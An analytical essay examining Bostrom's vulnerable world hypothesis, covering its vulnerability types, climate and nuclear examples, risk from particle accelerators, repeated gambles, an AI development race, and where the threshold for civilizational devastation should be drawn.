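The two parameters of the Sotos model are how many people have the means to end civilization and how likely each of them is to do it in a given year. The expected lifetime of the civilization is less than one divided by their product. If 100,000 people have the means and each has a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the product is 0.01, and civilization can expect to last at most about 100 years. Sotos estimates the first parameter from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and calculates a median survival time for human civilization of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society.

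The model also predicts that only one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 times the median survival time. It assumes a constant annual risk, so half of all civilizations are left after one median survival time, a quarter after two, and one in 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) after 80. A civilization that learned to protect itself after the first few decades would have better odds of surviving, since its annual risk would fall.

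Halving the number of willing people is worth much more here than in Bostrom's estimate, because it doubles civilization's expected lifetime. How much it reduces the probability of catastrophe depends on the period. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, halving it lowers the chance that civilization ends within a century from 63 to 39 per cent. If the annual risk is 10 per cent, that chance is more than 99 per cent with or without the halving. Halving the risk doesn't change whether the catastrophe eventually happens, but an extra century of survival is still worth having.

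In Sotos's model, the number of attackers, their motivation and the time civilization has left can vary continuously, but every attack ends civilization. Suppose instead that only one attack in ten did so and the other nine each killed 100 million people. Cutting the model's annual risk to a tenth could represent this, but it would make civilization look ten times safer and leave out the 900 million deaths from the other nine attacks.

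Bostrom's Type-1 includes attacks that aren't catastrophic by themselves. Each attack can do any amount of harm, and the harms are added together, so a million deaths in each of a thousand cities can count much like a billion deaths from one release. This answers part of the objection that Bostrom's types don't account for harm that comes in degrees.

The yes-or-no line still applies to the total. Uncertainty about the inputs makes the jump at 15 per cent less abrupt. Someone who is unsure whether each attack would kill 100,000 people or 200,000 can only give a probability that the total crosses the line, and that probability varies smoothly. But 8,300 attacks that each killed 10,000 people would kill 83 million people and still add nothing to that probability.

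## How does Type-2b turn many small harms into one verdict?

Bostrom defines a Type-2b vulnerability as a level of technology at which, in the semi-anarchic default condition, a great many actors have incentives to do something "slightly damaging", and the combined effect of their actions is civilizational devastation. The incentives are ordinary, such as money, status and convenience, so nobody has to want any harm, whereas a Type-1 vulnerability needs people with very unusual motives. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars or cut down trees did so.

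Type-2b looks like the most direct answer to the objection from graded harm, because it counts the total harm from many acts, none of which is catastrophic alone. The harms need not come from one invention, since the definition refers to a level of technology rather than a particular technology.

If half of the world's 8.3 billion people act and 15 per cent of the population dies, each person who acts causes 0.3 deaths on average (1.245 billion deaths divided by 4.15 billion people). Each action is therefore "slightly damaging" only if each person acts many times. For example, someone who drives every day for 50 years does so about 18,000 times. If all that driving caused 0.3 deaths, one day of it would account for about one sixty-thousandth of a death.

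### Worse global warming

Bostrom's main example is a world in which transient climate sensitivity, the medium-term warming that follows a change such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, is several times higher than it really is. Emissions that would have warmed the planet by 3 degrees Celsius would instead warm it by 15 or 20.

Bostrom suggests other changes that would make the problem worse. Fossil fuels could have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and harder to develop. Greenhouse gases could have built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures shot up. He thinks we may also have to assume that geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate, is infeasible.

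For real warming, Bostrom relied on climate assessments from 2014. Typical forecasts then put the rise between 2000 and 2100 at 3 to 4.5 degrees without significant action. Recent projections are lower. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in October 2026 that warming would reach 2.8 degrees by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6 if countries kept all their pledges. UNEP measures from pre-industrial times, which were cooler than 2000, so the gap between the old and new figures is wider than it looks. According to the newspaper Dawn, the expected rise a decade ago was around 4 degrees. But UNEP's current-policy figure has stopped falling. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8 degrees, down from 3.1 the year before.

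Bostrom writes that researchers usually expect 3 degrees of warming to be bad for human welfare on balance, and that 15 or 20 degrees would have "far greater civilization-destroying potential". He doesn't estimate how many people 3 degrees would kill or how much output it would destroy. Actual warming would make the hypothesis true as a Type-2b vulnerability only if it made devastation extremely likely, and he evidently doesn't think it does. UNEP warns, in an executive summary that Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, that each further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral reefs. Such changes make very bad outcomes more likely, but still far from "extremely likely".

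Bostrom's threshold is also hard to apply to damage that builds up slowly. If warming killed 1.245 billion people over 75 years, that would be 16.6 million deaths a year, and as with Type-1 attacks spread over centuries, it is unclear whether they would count as one event. The GDP criterion, a lasting fall of more than half, has a similar problem. If the world economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without warming, it would be 4.3 times its present size by 2100. If warming gradually destroyed half of that output, people would still produce more than twice as much as they do now, and GDP might never have fallen. Bostrom compares his threshold with the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less, so he seems to mean a fall from an earlier level. If so, a slow loss could be enormous and still never count as devastation.

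### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Bostrom admits in a note that "worse global warming" is a remote possibility. The atmosphere held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, compared with about 410 when he wrote. If the climate were as sensitive to carbon dioxide as this scenario requires, complex life would probably have had trouble evolving, and human civilization might never have arisen.

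He therefore suggests a less remote case involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that hardly occur in nature. CFCs damage the ozone layer and are also very potent greenhouse gases, kilogram for kilogram. If industry had found far more uses for them, and their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed, manufacturers might have released enough to cause a disaster before anyone noticed the warming.

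Countries phased out CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Bostrom counts this as a success and contrasts it with the world's efforts on global warming, which he says "do not inspire confidence". His definition of Type-2b covers incentives and their combined effect, but not how likely people are to agree to stop. Even if unlimited use of CFCs would eventually have devastated civilization, countries dealt with the problem without leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, which is some evidence that devastation was never extremely likely.

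One success doesn't prove that the odds were good, since countries may have been lucky that CFCs weren't more useful. In Bostrom's counterfactual, far more industries depend on CFCs, so giving them up costs more and the treaty is harder to negotiate.

### Saving a fraction of income

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how much the outcome depends on private gain. In the model, almost everyone in the world can take an action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income but harms everyone else. If half of the world's population takes it, the result is civilizational devastation. Few people will take the action if X is zero, but more will as X rises.

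Bostrom thinks half the population might take the harmful action for a small gain, "perhaps less than 1 per cent" of income, and notes that this fits how little most people give to global charity. But he allows that people may give up more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good.

In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69 per cent of the world's population is willing to contribute 1 per cent of personal income. If all of those people also refused to do harm for a gain of 1 per cent, at most 31 per cent would do it, and Bostrom's guess would be too low. But people can say yes in a survey without giving up any money, and his guess is about what they would actually do.

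Suppose that exactly half of the population would act for a gain of 1 per cent of their income, and that a dramatic rise in altruism doubles this threshold to 2 per cent. An action that saves people 0.5 per cent would not have tempted half of them even before the rise, and one that saves them 5 per cent still tempts more than half. The extra altruism prevents devastation only if the gain is between 1 and 2 per cent, which Bostrom calls "a relatively narrow band of scenarios".

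The share of cases that fall within the band depends on which gains are likely, and Bostrom gives no distribution. If gains ranged from 1 to 100 per cent of income and followed the log-uniform prior that he uses for Type-1, the band would contain 15 per cent of the cases in which half the population would otherwise have acted. If gains instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per cent, so that large ones were rare, the band would contain 63 per cent of those cases. Bostrom also notes that a small increase in benevolence could help indirectly, by making people more willing to support stronger governance.

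### If each person adds the same amount of harm

In Bostrom's model, the only damage that matters arrives when half of the population acts. Suppose instead that damage is proportional to the number of people acting, so that 15 per cent of the population dies if half the world acts and 30 per cent dies if everyone does. The comparison also needs a rule for how many people act, which Bostrom doesn't provide. A simple one is

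share who act = X / (X + T)

This is zero when X is zero, one half when X equals T, and close to one when X is much larger than T. The table applies it to a world of 8.3 billion people in which T rises from 1 to 2 per cent. In the all-or-nothing column, 15 per cent of people die if at least half the population acts, and otherwise nobody dies.

| Gain from acting (X) | Share who act, before and after | Deaths if damage is proportional, before and after | Lives saved, proportional | Lives saved, all-or-nothing |
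| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 33%, 20% | 10%, 6% | 332 million | 0 |
| 1% | 50%, 33% | 15%, 10% | 415 million | 1.245 billion |
| 1.5% | 60%, 43% | 18%, 13% | 427 million | 1.245 billion |
| 2% | 67%, 50% | 20%, 15% | 415 million | 0 |
| 4% | 80%, 67% | 24%, 20% | 332 million | 0 |
| 10% | 91%, 83% | 27%, 25% | 189 million | 0 |

The same change in behavior saves at least 189 million lives in every row when damage is proportional, but when damage is all-or-nothing, it saves 1.245 billion lives in two rows and none in the other four. If the six gains were equally likely, the average saving would be lower with proportional damage (352 million lives) than with all-or-nothing damage (415 million). But with proportional damage, someone trying to make people more altruistic could count on saving some lives without knowing the size of the gain.

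Bostrom's narrow band remains when the damage becomes proportional. If the gain is 4 per cent, deaths fall from 24 to 20 per cent of the population, which still counts as devastation. If it is 0.5 per cent, they fall from 10 to 6 per cent, and both figures are below the severity threshold. The total drops below 15 per cent only in the rows for 1 and 1.5 per cent, the same rows where altruism helps under all-or-nothing damage. The change has no benefit in the other four rows if the only question is whether civilization is devastated, although it saves between 189 and 415 million lives in each. Type-2b therefore keeps the same yes-or-no threshold as Type-1.

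The share of people who act depends only on the ratio of X to T, so halving the private gain X has the same effect as doubling T. Reducing the gain may be easier than making billions of people more altruistic. A tax on the harmful action could do this, as could a cheaper substitute. Solar and wind power are substitutes for fossil fuels, and UNEP reports that since the Paris Agreement people have installed them faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted.

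The result in the table also depends on people needing different gains before they give in. If everyone gave in at the same gain, the number acting would jump from none to all, and proportional damage would behave like all-or-nothing damage. Something similar could happen if people copied one another. Behavioral research suggests that many people are conditional cooperators, who are more likely to contribute to a common good if they believe others will. A small loss of trust could then lead many of them to stop cooperating at once.

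### Which damage curve fits which problem?

For greenhouse gases, the first step, from emissions to warming, is close to proportional. Five years of emissions at current levels add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1 degrees, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair. At that rate, avoiding a billion tonnes prevents about 0.0005 degrees of warming, whatever other countries do.

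Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. If damage were all-or-nothing and the world crossed the threshold anyway, the 63 countries would have achieved nothing. If damage is proportional to emissions, and all of their cuts were in carbon dioxide, five years at the lower level would prevent a tiny amount of warming, 0.0045 degrees, regardless of what the other 124 countries did.

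Harm rises less evenly with warming. Dawn reports that 2 degrees of warming would expose more than twice as large a share of the population to extreme heat as 1.5 degrees would, although the warming is only a third greater. When harm rises faster than temperature, avoiding the last tenth of a degree prevents more harm than it would if the two rose in proportion. Coral reef losses, by contrast, level off. Warming of 1.5 degrees would destroy at least 70 per cent of reefs and 2 degrees would destroy 99 per cent, leaving almost none for further warming to damage.

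Climate tipping points look most like Bostrom's all-or-nothing curve. Past a certain temperature, an ice sheet may keep melting even if the planet stops warming. But nobody knows exactly where these points are. If one is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees of warming, each tenth of a degree avoided within that range reduces the chance of crossing it by about 3.3 percentage points. The expected damage then rises in proportion to warming, even though the actual damage comes all at once.

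The climate also has several possible tipping points, so cutting emissions further would still help after crossing one. The time spent at high temperatures matters too. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5 degrees, the lower of the Paris Agreement's two limits, but says that exceeding it "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". It urges countries to limit the size and duration of the overshoot.

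"Worse global warming" fits the all-or-nothing curve better, at least in the version where temperatures shoot up after a long quiet period. Bostrom's "runaway mob", another Type-2b example, also fits it better. In that example, a growing mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, so each new member makes refusing more dangerous for the next person. The police might be able to break up a small mob, but a large one would keep growing.

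Bostrom thinks stronger surveillance could be important against threats like the mob. A few extra recruits at the wrong moment could make the mob unstoppable. In the "worse global warming" scenario, he thinks it is tolerable if a few polluters "slip through the cracks", because dangerous emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards. A few extra polluters would add a little warming.

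## How do Type-2a and Type-0 treat a catastrophe that is possible but not certain?

In Type-2b, many harms that are each too small to devastate civilization add up until they do, and the same is true of Type-1 unless one attack is enough. In Type-2a and Type-0, a single decision can do all the damage, and the probability of that damage comes in degrees. Two nuclear powers may never go to war, and a physics experiment that could conceivably destroy the planet almost certainly won't.

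### Safe first strike

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have both the means and the incentive to devastate civilization. Bostrom bases his example on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning each could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Nuclear strategists widely believe this made the standoff stable. Before then, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis.

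Nuclear-armed submarines helped most, because people thought no attacker could find and sink them all at once. Other ways to protect the ability to retaliate had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Hardened missile silos could survive an attack, but a country with enough of them might also be able to disarm its rival by firing first.

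In "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines different technical facts, under which neither side can count on being able to retaliate. Submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a wider area. Missile launches are so hard to detect that nobody can fire back before the missiles land. The side that strikes first survives fairly well, or at least expects to, since war planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter. Even if neither side wants a war, the fear that the other is about to start one can be enough to make a side strike first.

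The real world may have come closer to this than people realized. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a time when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, data processing and drones now threaten to undermine deterrence again, especially for states with small arsenals.

Bostrom has no formula for how strong the incentive to strike is, but a simple one shows how it varies. Let L be the loss a state expects if its rival strikes first, and c the loss it expects from retaliation if it strikes first itself. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability q, waiting costs qL on average and attacking costs c. Attacking therefore looks better whenever

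q > c / L

When both sides can retaliate, c is nearly as large as L, so a state would have to be almost sure of an attack before trying to preempt it. If new technology cuts c to half of L, the state only has to think an attack is just over 50 per cent likely, and if c is a twentieth of L, just over 5 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

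The formula assumes that leaders care only about their own country's losses and gain nothing from a war except safety. Bostrom considers a world where new manufacturing or energy technology has made land and raw materials worth conquering. That would lower c, and if the gains exceeded the damage from retaliation, attacking would look better even to a state that did not fear being attacked. Friendlier attitudes would have the opposite effect. Bostrom says "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

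The definition of Type-2a sets no minimum strength for the incentives and omits the words "extremely likely", which appear in the definition of Type-1. Read literally, it would cover the actual Cold War, when both superpowers could devastate civilization and each had some reason to fear waiting. But Bostrom calls fission a gray ball, so he presumably means incentives strong enough to make devastation the expected result.

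In a note, Bostrom describes a special case of Type-2a in which several regimes jointly reach the threshold by killing their own citizens. Today this would usually backfire, because it would cause revolts and wreck the economy. Rulers with an AI police force and robot workers would have less to fear. If ten such regimes each ruled 250 million people and killed half of them, 1.25 billion people would die, which is just over 15 per cent of humanity, while nine regimes would fall short of the threshold. Bostrom thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive for mass killing, since the police could keep a ruler in power without it and automation would create plenty of wealth to share.

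### Igniting the atmosphere

A Type-0 vulnerability needs no hostile act, only a technology with a hidden risk.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. He worried it might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945. Even so, the report Oppenheimer had commissioned, dated 1946, called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

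Another calculation, of the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, was badly wrong. American scientists predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats the test as a failure of modeling by people who understood the underlying theory and knew that the stakes were high.

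Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity. In a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, this is as easy to overlook as the contribution of lithium-7, and the Trinity test ends life on Earth in 1945.

Bostrom counts an accidental disaster as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. In a Type-0 case, the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate, because they believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

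Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, because the number of ill-intentioned people it requires is zero. Ordinary, responsible people can cause the catastrophe even after giving a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. Removing the entire apocalyptic residual would therefore not reduce the Type-0 risk. More caution could help, but only if less careful people didn't soon get the same technology.

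It is also unclear how much help stronger governance would be. The semi-anarchic default condition is part of the definitions of the other three types but not of Type-0, and well-coordinated actors would by stipulation make the same mistake. Bostrom notes that leaders with greater powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind. A world government could insist on more safety research, but it would still have to know which technologies to worry about.

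### When the safety analysis is wrong

Bostrom's clearer example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets". Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and physicists have speculated that it might be more stable. If so, a particle accelerator might produce a small, negatively charged clump of it called a strangelet, which could attract and convert atomic nuclei until the whole Earth was strange matter.

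Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Many of these collisions are far more energetic than any in an accelerator, and they have not destroyed the Moon. A 1999 analysis used cosmic rays to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, below two in a billion per year.

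Ord and colleagues point out that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

They give the example of a report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

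A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The RHIC analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument failed somewhere.

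The argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They allowed for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the original argument.

Very small probability estimates therefore deserve little trust by themselves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a newer and more powerful accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any human argument is far more likely than that to contain a mistake.

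Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than one. In a safety paper, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued first that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, known physics suggested that they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or similar ones would long since have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a billion. But arguments about the same physics are unlikely to be fully independent.

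Ord and colleagues then ask how large a risk would be acceptable. When they wrote, destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody could assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

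*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends paying attention to small chances of enormous harm, considers the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost everything. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Strangelets are different because physicists can describe how the disaster would happen.

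### A 1 per cent risk and a wartime rival

Bostrom then changes "Castle Bravissimo" so that the risk is known. Suppose careful calculations had shown a 1 per cent probability that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and the oceans, and finding out for certain would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they might have feared that Hitler would not wait, and decided that testing a bomb was better than risking a Nazi nuclear monopoly.

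If they went ahead and the atmosphere ignited, the disaster would still be an accident, but rivalry would have given them a reason to take the risk. Bostrom therefore says this version fits Type-2a, with a "probabilistic" harm. He calls such harms risk externalities, meaning chances of harm that one actor's choice imposes on everyone else. In 1945 the world had roughly 2.3 billion people, about 140 million of them in the United States. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone comes to 23 million expected deaths, 1.4 million of them American. A government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore 94 per cent of the expected harm.

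Fear of a rival can also be mistaken. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. Bostrom notes that this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb.

Whether the case is Type-0 or Type-2a depends on the reason for taking the risk, not on its size. If there had been no rival and everyone had agreed that nuclear technology was worth a 1 per cent risk, the same explosion would have been a Type-0 disaster. The boundary is blurred even for strangelets, because competition for national prestige may lead governments to fund more accelerators than they otherwise would.

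Bostrom's real-world example of a risk externality is a race to build machine superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses human abilities. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Suppose the leader's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing devastation if launched now, the rival's has a 10 per cent chance, and two more years of work would reduce the risk to 1 per cent for whichever launched first. If the rival will certainly launch unless the leader does, the leader halves the risk by going first. If both could trust each other to wait, the risk would be only 1 per cent. Even a developer who cared about everyone equally could therefore have a reason to launch an unsafe system.

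In 2026 many people at AI companies said that they were under this kind of pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that competition kept any single company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But he also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if needed. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had much more powerful unreleased models that they were struggling to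 make safe enough. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. The pressure is evidently real, but the companies can resist it at least for a while.

### What does the 1 per cent mean?

The vulnerable world hypothesis requires devastation to be "extremely likely", and a 1 per cent chance is far below that on any ordinary reading. Whether this is a problem depends on what kind of probability the 1 per cent is.

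In Bostrom's story, ten more years of study would show that the chance of ignition was either zero or one, so the 1 per cent measures the scientists' uncertainty. If the atmosphere can ignite, the first bomb will end civilization. On this reading, there is a 1 per cent probability that nuclear explosives are a black ball. This fits the hypothesis without changes, because Bostrom says that the strength of the reason for stronger governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A small probability therefore gives only a weak reason for it, though it is doubtful that governance is the right remedy for a Type-0 danger.

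The 1 per cent could instead be a chance that study could not remove, as in a fair lottery. Then even someone who knew all the physics could say only that the bomb would probably be harmless. Devastation would not be extremely likely, so a single test would do nothing to make the hypothesis true.

Suppose scientists in one world think there is a 10 per cent probability that an experiment is certain to kill everyone. In another world, they know that the experiment has a random 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each world has 8.3 billion people, runs the experiment once and faces no other danger, so expected deaths are 830 million in both. Yet Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis has a 10 per cent probability of being true in the first world and is false in the second. His framework thus accounts for uncertainty about whether a ball is black, but not for a known chance of disaster that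 is too small to make the ball black.

### Repeated gambles

One possible repair is to count all the risks that people take over time. The incentives behind a Type-2a vulnerability usually outlast a single decision, so a state or company that accepts a 1 per cent risk this year may accept another next year. If each gamble independently has probability p of causing devastation, the chance that at least one of n gambles does so is

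1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of 1 per cent, this becomes 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Risk per gamble | Gambles needed to pass 50 per cent | Gambles needed to pass 95 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

If people take a 1 per cent risk of devastation once a year, the chance that it has happened passes 50 per cent after 69 years and 95 per cent after 299. The hypothesis has no time limit, so if people are tempted to keep taking such risks with a technology, it could count as a black ball even though each use is probably safe.

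The calculation works only if the gambles are independent, and in "Castle Bravissimo" they mostly aren't. If the scientists' 1 per cent reflects ignorance about whether air can burn, the first explosion largely resolves that uncertainty. Over 299 identical tests, the probability that at least one ignites the atmosphere is then still 1 per cent, not 95. New designs can introduce new uncertainties, as Castle Bravo did, so the probability for a long series of different tests would be somewhere between the two.

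The risk may also change from one gamble to the next, so assuming a constant 1 per cent affects the result. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and people learn enough from each gamble to halve it, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long they continue. If it doubles each time, perhaps because each system is more powerful than the last, the total risk passes 50 per cent at the sixth gamble.

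Even where the repair works, it depends on how long people keep gambling. Suppose a world of 8.3 billion people takes 20 independent gambles, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and then stops for good. The chance that everyone dies is 18 per cent, and expected deaths are 1.5 billion, more than the 1.245 billion needed for civilizational devastation. But an 18 per cent chance is not "extremely likely", so the hypothesis is false of this world if it faces no other danger.

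## What depends on where the line for civilizational devastation is drawn?

The world that takes twenty gambles and stops is not vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, because an 18 per cent chance of disaster is too small. Other worlds don't count as vulnerable because the disaster would kill slightly too few people. The four vulnerability types don't change this, since all of them require civilizational devastation.

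| Type | Who causes the harm | What leads them to it | Harm required | Wording on likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | People in the apocalyptic residual | Hatred, delusion and other unusual motives | Civilizational devastation | "extremely likely" |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors | Incentives | Civilizational devastation | None |
| Type-2b | Very many actors | Incentives | Civilizational devastation | None |
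| Type-0 | Ordinary, responsible people | A risk they overlook | Civilizational devastation | "default outcome" |

The types therefore classify harm by its cause rather than its size. Terrorists, rival states, polluters or physicists whose experiment went wrong could each cause 100 million deaths, and the types would help distinguish these cases. But 100 million people are only 1.2 per cent of humanity, which is below the line for civilizational devastation, so none of the cases would be a vulnerability.

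Bostrom's types would still work with a lower or higher threshold. The Castle Bravo test was like a Type-0 disaster on a tiny scale, and the attack of 11 September 2001 was like one of the attacks that Type-1 describes. Bostrom himself lowered the threshold for his principle of differential technological development, which he first stated for existential risks and extended in the 2019 article to technologies that could "merely" devastate civilization.

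### Three cut-offs

Bostrom's definition treats three matters of degree as yes-or-no questions: how severe the harm is, how likely it is, and how far the world has moved out of the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom counts as civilizational devastation any destructive event "at least as bad as" the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade, so an event can qualify without reaching either threshold. A disaster that killed 14 per cent of humanity and blinded another 20 per cent could qualify. So could a 49 per cent fall in GDP that lasted 20 years, since it would destroy far more output than a 51 per cent fall that lasted 11. But Bostrom gives no way to weigh deaths against injuries or lost income, so the two thresholds are the only practical guide.

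Bostrom sets the probability cut-off at "extremely likely". In his informal version of the hypothesis, he writes that civilization "almost certainly gets destroyed", which suggests a figure well above 90 per cent.

The word "sufficiently" sets the remaining cut-off. A world escapes the danger if it leaves the default condition sufficiently, and Bostrom says the changes needed depend on the vulnerability. In the earlier arithmetic for Type-1, 8,300 attackers each had to kill 150,000 people to reach the severity threshold. If the police stopped 90 per cent of them, each of the remaining 830 would have to kill 1.5 million. That much policing would be sufficient if each attack killed a million people, but not if each killed two million.

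In the informal version, the policing or governance required would also be "historically unprecedented". If a few fairly ordinary rules, such as allowing only closely monitored companies to make DNA, were enough to prevent devastation, the informal version would be false. The formal version could still be true if adopting those rules counted as leaving the default condition.

### Why 15 per cent?

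Bostrom intends the severity threshold to mark harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he argues that harm short of extinction would be enough. Even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if that were truly necessary to prevent "occasional region-wide destruction". People who value national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

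Bostrom compares the threshold with the worst disasters of the twentieth century. As a share of the world's population, a death toll of 15 per cent would be more than double that of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. World GDP has never fallen by half in recorded history, and it mostly recovered from the Great Depression within a few years.

The Black Death came closer to Bostrom's threshold but did not reach it. According to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, it may have killed a third of Europe's population, 10 per cent of humanity at the time. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give a loss of 10 per cent as an example of how researchers define a global catastrophe, and add that most definitions include the Black Death.

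A threshold above all of these disasters makes some sense. Civilization recovered from each of them without a world government or unprecedented policing, which is evidence that it can survive harm on that scale in the semi-anarchic condition. Nobody has similar evidence for the loss of 15 per cent. But this is a reason to worry about anything worse than the Black Death, so it doesn't favor 15 per cent over 11 or 20.

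Bostrom's own examples suggest a figure lower than 15 per cent. In the "easy nukes" story, he expects strong public support for harsh measures after the ruin of "a few great cities", even if the police had to lock up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Three cities of ten million people each contain less than 0.4 per cent of humanity. Public support in a crisis doesn't make a policy right, but Bostrom also gives region-wide destruction as a case where more surveillance would be acceptable. Destroying a region of 100 million people would kill 1.2 per cent of humanity, and it would take 13 such disasters to pass 15 per cent.

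How bad a danger must be to justify a preventive measure also depends on how drastic the measure is. A much smaller danger would justify background checks in laboratories than would justify a world government, so a single threshold cannot be right for both.

Bostrom estimates the financial cost of one drastic remedy, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would look for suspicious activity and alert human officers. If this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Losing half of world GDP for ten years would destroy five years' worth of output, enough to pay for the system for 500 years. He thinks the system would plausibly save money even without counting the catastrophes it prevented, because it would reduce ordinary crime.

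If money were the only cost, then, a far smaller danger would justify the system. The stronger reasons for a high threshold are the loss of privacy and the risk of despotism, but Bostrom doesn't try to measure either. He says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, partly because they are already well known. Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of governance should look for unfamiliar downsides too. Without an estimate of those downsides, nobody can tell whether 15 per cent is the point at which the danger outweighs them.

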